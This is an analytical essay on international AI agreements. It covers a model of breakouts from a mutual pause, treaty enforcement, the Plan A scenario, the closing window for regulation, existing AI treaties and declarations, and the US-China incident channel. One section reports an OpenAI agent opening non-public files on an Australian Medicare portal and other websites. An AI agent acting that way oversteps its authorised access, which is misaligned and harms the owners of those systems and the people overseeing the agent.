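*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 working paper by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an agreement in which nobody can punish a successful breakout afterwards. In his main example, a leading country and a follower pause their AI research for 36 months while safety research continues, but either could secretly resume. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the two race; otherwise, the breakout succeeds.

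Gan derives the payoffs *C* = 2.5, *T* = 3.2 and *R* = 1.0, and 0.6 for a country that waits while its rival breaks out, from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which goes entirely to a country that advances alone and is otherwise split equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country.

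If π is the chance of detection in time, a cheat can expect π*R* + (1 − π)*T*. That is no better than *C* when π is at least (*T* − *C*) / (*T* − *R*). This is the same fraction as before, but it now sets the minimum chance of detection instead of the minimum level of patience. Here it is 0.7 / 2.2, or 32 per cent.

That threshold is surprisingly low, but meeting it only makes cheating a bad bet. A government that cheated anyway, through misjudgement or because it valued control more than Gan assumes, would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country in the example would pay for.

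The time available for detection also shrinks. When the pause starts, the follower is six months behind, but it would need 12 months to overtake a leader that stood still. About four-fifths of its progress comes from copying the leader's ideas. As it gets closer, there is less left to copy, so it has to rely on its own slower research to close the rest of the gap and move ahead.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that began after two years would have sixteen times as much computing power as at the start of the pause. In the model, quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research would start out four times as fast, but copying would not speed up. The follower would therefore catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12, although the gap between the two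 countries' AI had not changed.

A simplified version with constant speeds shows why the catch-up time falls. That time is ln(1 + *u*) / *c*, where *c* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and *u* is the initial ratio of copying to the follower's own research. If *c* is 0.133 and *u* is 3.9, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If the follower's own research is four times as fast, *u* falls to 0.98 and the catch-up time to about 5 months.

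When inspectors have less time to catch a cheat, they have to work harder, and monitoring costs rise in proportion. Mutual restraint raises each country's payoff from 1.0 to 2.5, so each will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring, to each country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
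| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the two countries could still deter each other, but they would rather race than pay that cost. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8, when the planned restart would come before a cheat could catch up. Doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Cooperation also ends earlier, at month 10.9, if the leader needs two months to restart after it detects a breakout.

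Agreements are harder to reach between more evenly matched rivals. A follower that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original cost, the two could not reach an agreement. If they were exactly level, any secret advance would put the cheater ahead, so an agreement could work only if a small lead were not decisive. For instance, if a decisive lead took 12 months of full-speed work, cooperation could last until month 12.4.

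Powell's rising states worried their rivals because everyone could see them growing stronger, but in Gan's model the danger grows while the visible gap stays the same. It follows from the model that a treaty that also stopped both countries adding chips would keep the danger from growing, but people would lose all the ordinary uses of those additional chips. Gan instead suggests cheaper inspections, a faster response and a commitment by both countries to the same amount of safety research. That commitment makes the agreement worth more to both, and in one illustration it extends cooperation to month 25.5.

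These dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he takes several other inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group. He also treats the leader as beaten once the follower passes the leader's frozen system. But in his model, a leader that noticed nothing for the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. A breakout therefore benefits the cheat only if it can exploit a temporary lead.

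The results also depend heavily on the assumed danger. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, far higher than in Gan's main example. A leader that believed this would rather stay paused than restart, so its threat to restart in response to a violation would not be credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation can then last only until month 10.4. If the risk is much lower, the agreement is hardly worth keeping and fails almost at once. The dates are more sensitive to these assumptions than the general conclusion that a pause can be stable when governments sign it and later become unstable without anyone breaking it.

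### Penalties and outsiders

Gan's two countries can punish cheating only by racing again. Barrett, who has studied other ways to enforce treaties, thinks a treaty must get countries to join, make them comply and require substantial action, all at once. Fixing one of these often weakens another. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, Canada and Japan demanded more generous accounting before they would ratify. By 2005 Canada's emissions were still 30 per cent above its target.

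Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to consent to its limit for that period, so it could insist on one loose enough to cancel the penalty. Barrett concludes that a punishment cannot deter if the offender has to inflict it on itself. An AI treaty would have the same flaw if it punished a country for exceeding the cap on training by giving it a lower cap next time.

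Threatened penalties usually become less believable as they become harsher. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members was an exception. Barrett notes that members never had to impose the ban, but that they had their own reason to, since it would have stopped production from moving to countries without controls.

Refusing to sell AI chips is probably the nearest equivalent. The threat is fairly believable because a state that withholds chips from a violator protects its own position, even if its chipmakers lose sales. An embargo would hurt most countries badly, but it would hurt China less as China's own chip industry grows, and it would work slowly against anyone who already had a large stock. In Gan's simulations, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months to its 12-month catch-up time, while halving the rate at which it picks up the leader's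 ideas adds 2.9 months. Better protection against spies might therefore do more than an embargo, though neither would stop a breakout already under way.

Chips are more useful for persuading countries to join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that offers its members security and access to AI infrastructure, and suppresses dangerous AI development in countries that stay out. Outsiders might well see this as two great powers protecting their lead. Barrett warns that penalties for breaking rules the target considers unfair may only provoke retaliation.

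In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett proves that a self-enforcing treaty can sustain full cooperation among only a "small" number of countries. Depending on the problem, three countries can be too many or two hundred few enough. Cooperation among all the world's countries holds only when they have little to gain from it. An AI agreement could start small because few countries can build the most powerful systems, but it would need more members as training became cheaper.

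### How an agreement would end

Most proposals to limit AI are meant to be temporary, so governments will want to know when the limits would be lifted. Finke examines this question for a treaty in which China and the members of NATO cap the computing power used in training, while some less capable states stay outside. A good condition for raising the cap would track the real danger, leave no room for argument about whether the parties had met it, respect their sovereignty and have some precedent.

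No condition does well on all four. A fixed end date is clear and familiar, but it isn't tied to safety, and companies could spend the last year preparing to advance rapidly once the cap ends. A rule that lifted the cap after a long period without AI accidents would be easy to manipulate, since anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might dislike its verdict or weigh the risks differently.

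Finke recommends a five-year term for the treaty, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. This postpones the hardest question but keeps the limits in force in the meantime. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer also left the details for later, but it set no binding limits while they were being negotiated.

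A party could leave earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which an outsider acquires enough chips to match the parties and starts building a data centre. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, so four months' notice would let a party respond before the outsider was ready. If no outsider could catch up, he would omit the exit clause.

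A four-month wait would be much too slow a response to cheating by another party. In Gan's example, a leader that had to wait four months before restarting could rely on the agreement only for about the first four months of the pause. A treaty would therefore need a separate rule that let an injured party resume work as soon as it had good evidence of a breach. But a government that wanted to race could abuse this rule by claiming to have found such evidence.

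### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an agreement of this kind is Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which is led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's *AI 2040* describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, actions by the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

As Gan summarises the plan, the two governments agree in 2029 not to race. They let AI improve under joint supervision until 2035, when it matches the best human experts, then pause for five years. Each side declares its computing power, lets inspectors count its chips and trains new models only in audited data centres. Research is open to both. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips,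 and that the technology for checking how chips are used is one or two years away.

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), each side would hold a switch that could destroy the chips its rival had added since the agreement began, in case the deal collapsed. Alternatively, each could build its new data centres in countries where the other could destroy them without killing anyone. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

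This deals with Gan's clock directly. If the end of the agreement also destroyed two years of new chips, a secret programme would have roughly the computing power it had at the start, and the other side would regain most of its time to respond. Neither government would need to fear that a long pause would leave it worse placed than an early race. But a switch that destroys a rival's chips is also a weapon. In a crisis, each government might be tempted to use its own switch while blocking the other's, and this advantage from striking first makes bargains hard to keep. Chips that a cheating government kept secret would also have no switch, so the arrangement could not destroy them.

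The AI Futures Project thinks a secret project would have less than a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden and winning in its scenario, so it would not be worth trying. Whether it is worth trying also depends on how the project would fail. With Gan's payoffs, a cheat with a 10 per cent chance of success can expect only 1.22 if failure means getting caught and facing a race. If failure means the project stays hidden but progresses too slowly, the cheat keeps the benefits of the agreement and can expect 2.57, slightly more than it would get by complying. A reader of the group's blog made a similar objection, that China might sign just to slow America down while it continued a secret project. The group acknowledges substantial uncertainty about secret projects in *Additional research for Plan A*, and says many of its members had different intuitions about them.

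Gan presents his model as a test that Plan A has to pass. Five years is much longer than any of the periods in his main example, but the comparison is only approximate because his pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, well before Plan A's pause would, and he does not model the destruction of new chips. His use of the plan's numbers also doesn't provide independent support for the plan. Gan's model and Plan A both suggest that a long pause would need a way to limit what each side could do with the chips it accumulated.

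### Is the window closing?

Plan A assumes that governments could still impose a pause in 2035. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, doubts that they can count on this. Barnett works at MIRI, and his paper from August 2026 asks what could stop governments from restraining AI even after they had decided to. He describes fifteen developments and judges how easily governments could reverse each of them:

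| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better training methods; new kinds of AI that need less computing power to train; the creation of catastrophically dangerous models; the release of such models; the release of AI that can survive and spread by itself |
| Difficult to reverse | Chips too scattered to track; chip production spread over many factories; training across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a more divided world or a war between the great powers |
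| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitors; the influence of AI companies; refusal to accept inspections; unwillingness to punish violators |

Most of the reversible obstacles are political. A president who rejects inspections this year, for example, can accept them next year. The obstacles that are almost impossible to reverse are technical, because nobody can make engineers forget a better training method.

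Training a model is especially hard to undo. It may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train one, but only a few to run it. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no method exists for proving that a developer has deleted every copy. Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to watch every cluster that could run it instead of only the few that could train it.

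How soon the window might close is much less certain. Estimates suggest that better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only one after about ten years at the slowest rate, or less than three years at the fastest. Barnett accepts that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty makes his claim hard to test, because conditions shortly before the window closed would look much as they do now.

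The opposite view is that waiting helps, because governments will agree to more once something has frightened them. Roussel and colleagues count incidents of unpredictable AI behaviour among the reasons opinion is changing, though they think the room for a moratorium is currently limited. Barnett also expects leaders to become more willing to accept inspections if they come to believe the alternative is a race to catastrophe.

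A warning helps most when it makes each government afraid of its own AI as well as its rival's. Suppose an accident convinced both governments that a lone breakout had a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe instead of 20. By Gan's formulas, *T* would fall from 3.2 to 2.7, and a 12 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating. But an accident that only made them more afraid of a mutual race could do harm. If a government thought a race had more than about a 53 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, with everything else unchanged, it would rather stay paused than respond to a breakout, so its rival could cheat without expecting a response.

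The 1963 test ban came within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, but eighteen years after Hiroshima. The delay was dangerous, but a nuclear agreement remained technically possible because bombs could not be copied the way software can. Governments might not have eighteen years to agree on AI, and an accident bad enough to convince them might involve a model that had already spread.

Barnett is probably right that delay makes an agreement harder to check and enforce. Incidents could plausibly make governments more willing to agree, but only if the right kind happens early enough. His immediate proposals make sense either way. He wants governments to find out where their chips are, require new ones to report their location, pay for research on monitoring, make AI companies report what their models can do, and share some of this information with rivals. These steps would cost little compared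 with a pause and would leave governments free to decide against one.

His advice to keep chip production concentrated is more awkward because it relies partly on export controls on chipmaking equipment. These controls would make new chips easier to track for now, but they also spur China's own chip industry and give China less reason to trust the government it would have to reach an agreement with.

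## What states have agreed on AI

Governments have made dozens of agreements about AI. Almost all of them are soft law, meaning declarations, principles and political commitments that create no legal obligation. A state that ignores one may damage its reputation, but other states gain no right to compensation or countermeasures. Neither of the two main binding instruments limits the AI a government may build for its own defence.

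### Two binding instruments

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened the first treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. China took no part in drafting it. Parties to this Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must make sure their public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks of AI systems and give people whose rights those systems violate a way to complain. Each party must also deal with risks from private companies, but can either apply the treaty's rules to them or take other measures.

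The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. A year after it opened for signature, too few had done so. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided these comply with international law, and it does not cover national defence. If one party accuses another of a breach, the two are supposed to negotiate or take the matter to a conference of the parties, but the treaty gives no court the power to decide. The United States could therefore ratify the treaty and then build a superintelligence for its armed forces without violating it.

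The EU's AI Act, which has applied in stages since it became law in August 2024, has much stronger enforcement. It binds companies directly, wherever they are based, if they sell AI systems in the EU or if customers there use the output. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those that pose systemic risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such risks. Developers of these models must test for the risks, reduce them, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw the model.

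The EU's AI Act binds OpenAI but not the American government. A company that finds the duties too heavy can keep a model out of Europe, and the Act mostly exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. It also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore has some influence over how American companies build commercial products, but almost none over a government that wants AI for strategic advantage.

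### Autonomous weapons

Since 2014, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have been discussing one kind of military AI, lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. The 1980 treaty restricts mines, incendiary weapons and some others through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new protocol.

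The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The parties agreed that a group of government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026.

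Large majorities make little difference under a consensus rule. In a UN General Assembly committee a month before the conference, 163 states, more than are party to the convention, backed a call for negotiations. Any party will again be able to block whatever the experts recommend in 2028.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) once banned a weapon before armies used it widely. In 1995 the parties agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. Those lasers could do little for armies that other weapons could not. Autonomous drones are far more useful, especially where an enemy jams the link between a drone and its pilot, so the laser ban is probably a weak precedent for restricting them.

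Countries that want a ban could also negotiate one among themselves, as others did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Such a treaty can still influence countries that don't join by making a weapon less acceptable, and the United States used hardly any anti-personnel mines for decades after 1991. But it supplied them to Ukraine in 2024, and the next year five countries that felt threatened by Russia gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty.

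### Declarations and summits

The other agreements on AI are not binding. This table lists the main ones and whether each of the two leading AI powers endorsed them.

| Agreement | Main content | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Trustworthy AI that respects human rights | Yes | Only a G20 version |
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | Ethical standards for AI | Not a member then | Yes |
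| Hague call to action (2023) | Responsible military use of AI | Yes | Yes |
| US political declaration (2023) | Responsible military use of AI | Yes | No |
| G7 code of conduct (2023) | Voluntary practices for developers of advanced AI | Yes | No |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Shared concern about the most capable models | Yes | Yes |
| UN General Assembly resolution (March 2024) | Safe and trustworthy civilian AI | Yes | Yes |
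| Seoul blueprint (2024) | More detailed principles for military AI | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | Inclusive and sustainable AI | No | Yes |
| A Coruña declaration (2026) | Military AI | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Wider access to AI, with voluntary cooperation on safety | Yes | Yes |

The two governments have both signed statements of concern and general principle, but none of them limits how powerful a model either country may train. In the Bletchley Declaration, for example, they acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate further on understanding the risks, but a government can keep that promise while racing to develop more powerful AI.

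Soft law can become firmer when a powerful actor adopts it. The EU modelled the AI Act's definition of an AI system on the OECD's, so American companies that sell in Europe now have to take account of that definition. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies on how they would handle severe risks, and about a dozen companies had such policies a year later. But the companies write these policies themselves and can change them when a competitor gets ahead.

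In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the subject. Both deal only with civilian AI. The panel's 40 experts will summarise the evidence on AI each year without recommending policies. When the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against.

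A panel like this could make restraint easier by persuading a sceptical government that an uncontrolled race is dangerous. American opposition makes that less likely, because the panel's findings matter most if American and Chinese officials believe them.

Some newer groups are aligned with either China or the United States. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, and its membership has grown from 29 countries to 37, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding arrangement with 26 signatories that aims to secure supplies for the AI industry and reduce dependence on China. The editorial compares the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but weakens the comparison by noting that Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Australia signed a new Pax Silica declaration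 in November and within days agreed to hold a dialogue on AI safety with China. Middle-sized countries seem to want access to both powers' technology more than they want to choose a side.

### The Australian break-in

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks, such as browsing and running programs, with little supervision.) None of the instruments above sets out how the Australian and US governments should respond, so they have to rely on general international law.

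That law had required rather little of the United States beforehand. Both countries belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires its members to criminalise intentional unauthorised access to computers and to help each other investigate it. American law already does this. No treaty required the American government to license OpenAI's agents or supervise its tests.

A state must also not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, because it found that Albania must have known about the minefield. To rely on the rule, Australia would have to show that American officials knew what the agent was doing, or perhaps that they clearly should have known, and did nothing. Governments also disagree about how far the rule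 binds them online. Some deny that reading another state's files without damaging anything is illegal, a position that benefits countries with large spy agencies.

The break-in was almost certainly not an act of the United States either. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a private company's conduct counts as a state's only in a few situations, such as when the company exercises governmental powers granted by law, when it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

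Courts interpret control strictly. In the Nicaragua case, the judges did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because American officials had not effectively controlled the operations involved. If training and paying a rebel army was not enough, regulating a software company or buying its products would not be either. The United States would probably be responsible if one of its spy agencies had been running the agent. A state is responsible for its own organs even when they exceed their instructions, so it could hardly escape responsibility by arguing that the software had acted on its own.

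States could choose a stricter rule for AI companies, as they did for space companies. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a government is responsible for what its private companies do in space and must authorise and supervise them. A 1972 convention also requires a launching state to pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault. When a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. A similar rule for AI agents would give the American government a reason to watch OpenAI's tests more closely, but it would also make governments reluctant to sign.

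Since the United States had probably broken no rule, Australia had no right to take countermeasures. It could not sue at the International Court of Justice without American consent. It could still take lawful but unfriendly steps, such as cancelling government contracts with OpenAI, and it could apply its own law. Unauthorised access to restricted data is a crime in Australia, but the offence requires intent, and a prosecutor might struggle to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant the agent to open those files. If the files contained personal information, the privacy regulator could investigate and seek a penalty. Australian investigators would need American help to get evidence from the company, and the United States, as a close ally, would probably give it.

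OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into several websites, including one in Australia, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The matter does not seem to have become a legal dispute between the American and Australian governments. This was mainly because the two countries have good relations, so Australia had little reason to suspect an American attack on its health system. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the article, points out that nobody knows how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no attack was under way if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure.

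### What a hotline can do

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem during the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the two capitals took hours to arrive. Near the end of the crisis, Soviet leaders broadcast a message over the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages are harder to misunderstand and give the reader time to think. Each side wrote in its own language.

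During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading towards the ship to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

Nobody could force either government to use the hotline or to be honest on it. It worked because neither wanted to start a war by mistake, and because the side receiving a message could check some of it. Soviet forces in the area, for example, could watch where the American aircraft went.

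A message about an AI incident would need something similar to be convincing. Suppose Chinese officials find an American company's agent inside the control system of a power grid, and think there is a 30 per cent chance that the intrusion is a deliberate attack. If Washington only denies it, they learn nothing, because an attacker would deny it too. But Washington could also give them the addresses the agent is using, so that they can shut it out. An innocent government might do this nine times in ten, and an attacker only three times in ten, because it would ruin its own operation. If the officials received the addresses, their estimate would fall from 30 to 12.5 per cent. If they did not, it would rise to 75 per cent. A channel that one side fails to use in a crisis can therefore increase suspicion.

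The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 went a little further by setting rules of conduct. American and Soviet warships had been following each other so closely that some collided, and in 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying close to an American aircraft carrier. The agreement required captains to stay clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships. Naval officers from both countries met every year, without publicity, to review incidents.

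Confidence-building measures like these make accidents and misunderstandings less likely without limiting anyone's weapons. The naval agreement needed no enforcer because each captain could see at once whether the other was following the rules, and could respond in kind if not. Complying weakened neither fleet, so relative gains hardly mattered. Serious incidents became much rarer but did not stop. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

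The same methods have worked less well between the United States and China. In 2014 the two armed forces agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air, but in 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft over the previous two years, more than in the decade before that. China has less reason than the Soviet Union had to make encounters safe, because it would like American patrols near its coast to stop. The Soviet navy wanted to sail the oceans freely, as the American navy did. Telephone links have not always helped either. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his counterpart.

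An AI channel will also have to deal with events that neither side can see clearly. A captain can tell that a ship is about to hit his, but the owner of a hacked server may not know for weeks that an AI agent was responsible, or whose it was.

### The US–China channel

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials objected to export controls on chips, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Two years later in Beijing, Trump and Xi revived the idea and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

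The United States and China went further at their Washington summit in September 2026 by agreeing to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The two official accounts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, match almost word for word except in what they call the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese version has an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government evidently did not feel bound to use it. The disagreement is trivial, but it arose within a day, over a point that anyone could check by reading two short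 documents.

Berkowitz notes that neither side explained which incidents would count or what each would have to report. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked AFP whether an incident would mean a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. The answers matter because the two governments may want different things from the channel. If American agents broke into a Chinese network, Beijing would want to know quickly. If a Chinese company copied an American model, Washington might use the channel to complain, which would make Chinese officials less eager to answer.

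The summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). It ended without a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). The two sides have begun something like the "habit of talking" that the piece's title calls for.

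On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

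Sharing testing methods might be more valuable than the hotline. Neither country would lose much of its lead by sharing them, and doing so could bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together. But exchanging best practices does not oblige anyone to use them, and neither country would necessarily show the other its own test results.

The leaders' next day of talks, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced little more in writing. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on superintelligence, but the ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as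 Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He also called the technology almost completely good, but with some bad elements that people had to watch. Xi had argued in July for shared international rules and technical standards. The two positions do differ, but the contrast makes China look somewhat better than it should, since Beijing would have a large say in rules written by an organisation it founded and has accepted no limit on its own most powerful models.

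Trump's position does not rule out a bilateral channel, because a hotline imposes no controls and involves no global body. It probably does rule out the inspections and caps discussed in the last few sections, at least while he holds it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chan is right about the effect of that confidence, talks could become harder to sustain once China caught up.

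### Human control of military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Xinhua's account has only Xi's general remark about human control and does not mention military decisions or any agreement by Trump.

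Bessent also described the agreement in two quite different ways. In one, humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which could include a drone choosing which vehicle to attack. In the other, no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. A government could comply by having a general approve an offensive and then letting software choose every target.

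The narrower version would require little change. Pentagon policy since 2012 has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Xi seems unlikely to let a computer start a war. The broader version would be a serious restriction, but it fits badly with the United States' opposition, in Geneva that same week, to a mandate for binding rules on autonomous weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. Both armed forces therefore have a reason to remove humans from the quicker decisions.

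Liao still sees a use for the understanding. He argues that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A person who has ten seconds to approve a target has little part in the decision. A serious rule would have to specify how much time and information that person needs, and even then the other side could hardly check compliance from outside.

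An earlier agreement was narrower and better documented. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the affirmation. It was also only a political commitment, but an official in either country who wanted to delegate that decision to AI would have to justify departing from their own government's published position, which is harder than denying what an American minister said on television.

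More than a week after the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, Udinmwen writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November under Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who had also led the first session in September, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

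### How to tell whether the channel works

More meetings would be weak evidence, because both leaders gain from looking responsible whether or not their armies and companies change anything. Better evidence would be a government accepting a disadvantage it would have been unlikely to accept without the channel.

The clearest case would be the United States warning China, before China had noticed, that a US company's AI agent had entered a Chinese network. Such a warning would embarrass the company and might reveal what its agents can do, so officials would send it only if they thought Chinese suspicion was the greater danger, or that China would do the same for them. A Chinese warning about a Chinese model would be just as informative. Outsiders might never hear of either warning, which makes the channel's successes harder to observe than its failures.

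Some preparations would be visible sooner. The two governments could publish a definition of an incident, name the offices that answer at any hour, and test the channel regularly, as operators of the 1963 hotline did. The American government would also need to require its companies to report such incidents promptly so that it could pass the information on. That would be a modest change in American law, and failure to make it would suggest that Washington does not expect to use the channel much.

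Disputes over other matters will test the AI dialogue more severely. China suspended several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The AI dialogue has so far survived a smaller dispute. The leaders still met in Shenzhen three days after Washington issued its rule on remote access to chips, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) describes as a new source of friction. That is mildly encouraging, but both leaders also wanted to keep their trade truce. A crisis over Taiwan would give them much stronger reasons to stop talking, just when an explanation would be most useful.

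## Replacing anarchy with a higher authority

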